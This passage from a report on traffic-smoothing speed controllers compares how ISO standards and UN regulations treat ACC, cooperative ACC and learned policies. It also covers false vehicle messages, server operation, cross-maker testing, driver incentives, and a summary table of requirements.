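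ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), is the international standard for ACC. Its tests cover stopping behind another car, detection range, choosing the right vehicle to follow, and curves. They do not cover string stability or any effect on the cars behind. The standard also does not require ACC to react to stationary objects. Its definition of set speed allows a control system outside the ACC to supply the value, which leaves room for a learned policy that adjusts the factory settings. A fourth edition was at the draft ballot stage in 2026.

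The equivalent for CACC is ISO 20035, or ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2019). Its introduction lists significant damping of traffic disturbances and higher lane capacity among the benefits, but its tests measure neither. They cover radio range, whether the car identifies the right vehicle, changes between operating modes, and responses to a recommended speed or time gap. According to ISO, the standard excludes platooning and any system that combines messages from cars with guidance from the road. ISO confirmed the standard in 2024, and *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), an entry from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft amendment dated April 2026.

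Other standards deal with harm to people. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, for example because a sensor or an algorithm cannot handle a situation. A network that gives a bad command in unfamiliar traffic is a typical case. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts this work to AI, including errors that come from training data. These standards largely do not cover a controller that lengthens traffic jams without endangering anyone.

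ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, but UN regulations bind the countries that apply them. Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024 and was later amended (United Nations, 2025). The regulation does not cover a speed controller alone, but would apply if a maker sold the controller with sustained steering assistance. Under it, the driver remains responsible throughout. The driver or the road's speed limit determines the maximum speed, so a server could slow a car but not make it exceed that maximum. One way to comply with the rule on following distance is to tell the driver when the setting is below 2 seconds, as it would be for a CACC car at 0.6 s.

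A newer UN regulation, No 185, covers cars that do all the driving themselves, so it would not apply to a speed controller that a driver supervises. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the main requirements for makers are an audited safety management system, evidence that the car drives at least as well as a competent human, and continuous monitoring after sale. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

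In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and do not need approval before sale. Those standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and lights rather than how one car follows another. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, asked for views on a parallel global text for driverless cars in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA explains that countries that have signed the underlying agreement are expected to begin adopting such a text, in whole or in part, or explain why not. The text therefore does not bind American carmakers until the US adopts it.

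### Does any rule test the effect on traffic?

Regulation 171 comes closest to a requirement on traffic flow. A system must "aim to avoid disruption to the flow of traffic", and officials judge this during drives on public roads. UNECE uses "aim to" for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet, and the regulation sets no numerical limit on disruption. The draft of Regulation 185 has a similar clause on unreasonable disruption. Under British guidance on that clause, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a car may still slow for traffic lights or join from a slip road, even though others have to adjust.

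An official who judges these controllers by riding in the car could reach the wrong conclusion. A wave-damping car that opens a three-second gap may look like an obstruction, while an ACC car that keeps up with its leader looks smooth. The official cannot see the disruption the ACC car causes because it appears many cars further back.

A better test would need only two cars. The leader would vary its speed slowly, for example over 40 seconds, and the follower would pass the test if its speed varied no more than the leader's. Gunter and colleagues made similar measurements on cars they had no special access to. Regulation 171 already limits how a car may affect the vehicle behind it, since a lane change must not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s². A further opportunity to add such a test may come soon, because a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs foresees at least two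 rounds of amendments to the rules for driverless cars, although ACC would need its own amendment.

### False data

Every design relies on data that may be wrong, whether through a fault or because someone has tampered with it. The CACC formula shows how much one false value can do. Suppose the car ahead holds a steady speed but its messages report a commanded acceleration of 2 m/s². The follower closes up until its radar feedback cancels the false command:

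$$k_p\,e+2=0.$$

With the low gain of $k_p=0.2$, the following car settles 10 m too close. At 25 m/s and a time gap of 0.6 s, the correct gap is the standstill distance plus a moving gap of 15 m, so the error removes two thirds of the moving gap. At a time gap of 0.25 s, the correct moving gap is only about 6 m, and the cars would collide unless the standstill distance made up the difference.

The car can guard against this by comparing the message with its own radar. A leader that really accelerated at 2 m/s² would be 2 m/s faster after one second. The controller can also limit how much a message contributes, and a limit of 0.5 m/s² reduces the error in the example to 2.5 m. A digital signature helps establish who sent a message, but a car with a faulty sensor can sign a false one.

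A false target from a server reaches many cars at once. Each car's own gap control should prevent collisions, but a fleet that slows down for no reason could cause a jam. The cars also need accurate positions. In the 100-car test, position errors made some cars apply the rules for the wrong direction of travel. A purely local policy avoids these risks but still depends on the car's sensors and on software updates. If every car runs the same neural network, a corrupted update or an undiscovered weakness affects all of them.

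Regulation 171 requires makers to protect the system against unauthorised changes, and UN Regulation No 155 requires them to manage cyber security throughout the vehicle's life. If a server guides the car, the server's operator would need similar duties, because much of the risk lies outside the car.

### Who runs shared guidance, and who answers for it?

A road authority is the obvious operator for a speed server, because everyone on the road benefits and a carmaker could not charge most of them. The CACC standard also assumes that recommended speeds and gaps come from the local traffic management system and that drivers choose whether to follow them. One model for funding is the learned signs on Interstate 24, which Zhang and colleagues built with the help of a US Department of Transportation grant, for a road that already had variable speed limits. A grant can pay for a trial, but daily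 use needs a permanent budget for data, staff and repairs.

The federal manual on traffic signs limits how far the speed may drop from one sign to the next. Speeds sent directly to cars would need a comparable rule, and each target speed would need a time and place after which a car ignores it. If each carmaker ran its own server, two programs could respond to the same jam without coordinating and together slow traffic too much.

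Responsibility is harder to settle. Regulation 171 and the CACC standard both leave it with the driver, which is reasonable for the gap ahead, which the driver can see, but much less so for a target based on traffic a kilometre away. One workable division would make the carmaker responsible for safe driving under any target or with no target, the server's operator responsible for keeping targets recent and within agreed limits, and the driver still responsible for supervising the car. The agreement would also have to cover an outage that affects the whole fleet at once.

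### Cars from different makers

Regulators approve one vehicle type at a time, but traffic waves pass through all of them. By a rough comparison, an AV that halves every wave reaching it could offset the amplification from about 70 of the simulated Interstate 24 drivers in their worst case, but from only three of the ACC sedans that Gunter and colleagues tested. Improving ordinary ACC could therefore help traffic as much as adding wave-damping cars, and those cars may not work without it.

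Learned policies from different makers may also interact badly, because each was trained among simulated human drivers or copies of itself. Makers could test this without revealing their networks by exchanging sealed software that takes in observations and returns commands. For CACC, they would have to agree on the message format and on how accurately a car carries out the acceleration it announces, because even small differences in dead time lengthen the shortest stable gap.

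### Why would an owner leave it on?

Drivers in the study by Shladover and colleagues preferred short gaps, which suit CACC, but wave damping requires longer ones. They also tended to switch their systems off in dense traffic, where wave damping is most useful. Under Regulation 171, assistance is off at the start of each trip, so drivers must turn it on. If 6 per cent of cars have a controller and half their owners turn it on, only 3 per cent of cars are using it.

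Drivers often object that other cars will fill a long gap. According to the CACC standard, short gaps should lead to fewer cut-ins, but cut-ins still broke up the closely spaced platoons in the Dutch trial. Road tests have not shown how many more cut-ins a learned policy's longer gap would attract.

The time lost is small, though. In a lane carrying 2,200 vehicles an hour, one passes about every 1.6 seconds. A car that restores its gap after another vehicle cuts in therefore arrives about 1.6 seconds later, and 20 cut-ins delay it by about half a minute. Opening the gap from 1.4 to 3 seconds adds a one-time delay of 1.6 seconds. In the simulated traffic with waves, the combined Interstate 24 controller lowered average speed by 2.1 per cent, which adds 26 seconds to a 20-minute trip. So drivers who switch the controller off are more likely to be annoyed at being overtaken than to have lost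 much time.

The owner gets a steadier ride and probably saves some fuel, but most of the benefit goes to others. If one AV and the 24 drivers behind it all saved the same amount, the owner would receive 4 per cent of the total. Korbmacher and colleagues see the same conflict between individual and collective interests in today's ACC. Their buffer strategy would also need someone to accept the long gap for everyone else's benefit.

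A road authority could compensate owners with a toll discount or access to a faster lane, but it would then have to collect data on people's journeys to check that the controller was on. Regulators could instead require new ACC systems not to amplify traffic waves. That would spread the cost across all buyers and would not depend on drivers' goodwill. However, it would ensure only stable following, without the extra damping needed to offset human drivers.

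### The three designs side by side

A local policy needs the fewest agreements because one carmaker can install it on its own. CACC has the clearest safety calculations but depends on other makers' cars, while server guidance requires someone to run a public service.

| Requirement | Local learned policy | Server-guided learned policy | CACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Gap filter that works if the network fails; formal check where the network is small enough | The same, with targets that are missing, late or false | Stability proof using measured lags for each model; gap filter |
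| Physical tests | Cut-ins, cut-outs, hard braking and radar loss | The same, plus a server outage affecting many cars | The same at the shortest gap, plus message loss and cars of different makes |
| Evidence on traffic | Smaller waves behind the car | Comparison of the same fleet with guidance on and off | Stable lines of mixed makes; measured lane flow |
| Data to protect | Sensors and software updates | Also the server, its traffic data and each car's position | Sensors, software updates and messages between cars |
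| Parties that must agree | Carmaker and regulator | Also the road authority, data suppliers and other makers using the server | Regulator and all makers whose cars exchange messages |
| Responsibility to settle | Carmaker or supervising driver | Also the server's operator | Also the maker of the car that sent a false message |
| Owner's reason to use it | Steadier ride and some fuel saving, perhaps with a reward for the longer gap | The same, plus earlier response to jams ahead | Short gaps and a smooth ride, but only behind another equipped car |
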